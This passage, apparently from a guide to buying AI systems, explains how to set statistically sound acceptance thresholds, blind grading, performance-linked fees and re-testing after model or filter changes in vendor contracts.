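A performance threshold needs more care because chance also affects the acceptance test. Suppose a vendor promises that staff will accept 85% of the system's work, and the buyer tests 200 tasks. If the pass mark is also 85%, a system that is exactly as good as promised will fail nearly half the time, so a sensible vendor will refuse the term or charge for the risk. If the pass mark is 162 out of 200, or 81%, that system will pass about 95% of the time, while one with a true rate of 75% will pass only about 3% of the time. A system with a true rate of 80% will still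 pass about 40% of the time, so a buyer who can't accept that risk needs a larger test.

The buyer and seller also have to agree on who grades the work, because a buyer who wants its money back has a reason to reject good work and a seller has a reason to excuse bad work. They can write the metric and a few sample decisions into the contract, keep the grading blind, and send disputed tasks to a person both accept. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* points out that non-experts sometimes confuse accuracy with precision, the share of a system's positive answers that are right. If a contract promises "95% accuracy" without defining it, the two sides may later disagree about what it means.

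The fee can fall with performance instead of depending on a single pass mark. In the example where each percentage point is worth $5,000 a year, a fee that drops by $5,000 for every point below 85% would roughly compensate the buyer. It would also give the vendor a reason to quote a realistic figure, because exaggeration would cost it money. The buyer can hold back part of the price until performance has been measured.

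These terms protect the buyer only while the product stays the same. TAIRC lists changes that may invalidate earlier tests even though the product's name hasn't changed, including a new model version, revised system instructions, an altered safety filter and a new subcontractor. The contract should specify which of these require notice and a new test. It should also let the buyer return to the previous version if the new one fails. A reseller may be unable to promise that, in which case the buyer should have the right to leave without penalty.

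For these re-tests, the buyer should keep some tasks that no vendor's system has received and add new ones from recent work. It should also expect false alarms. If a buyer tests every month, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a decline, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Requiring a second test on fresh tasks before any penalty applies cuts the chance of a wrongful penalty to about 3%. A second test can miss a real decline that the first one caught, so the buyer should be free to suspend use while it checks a serious drop.
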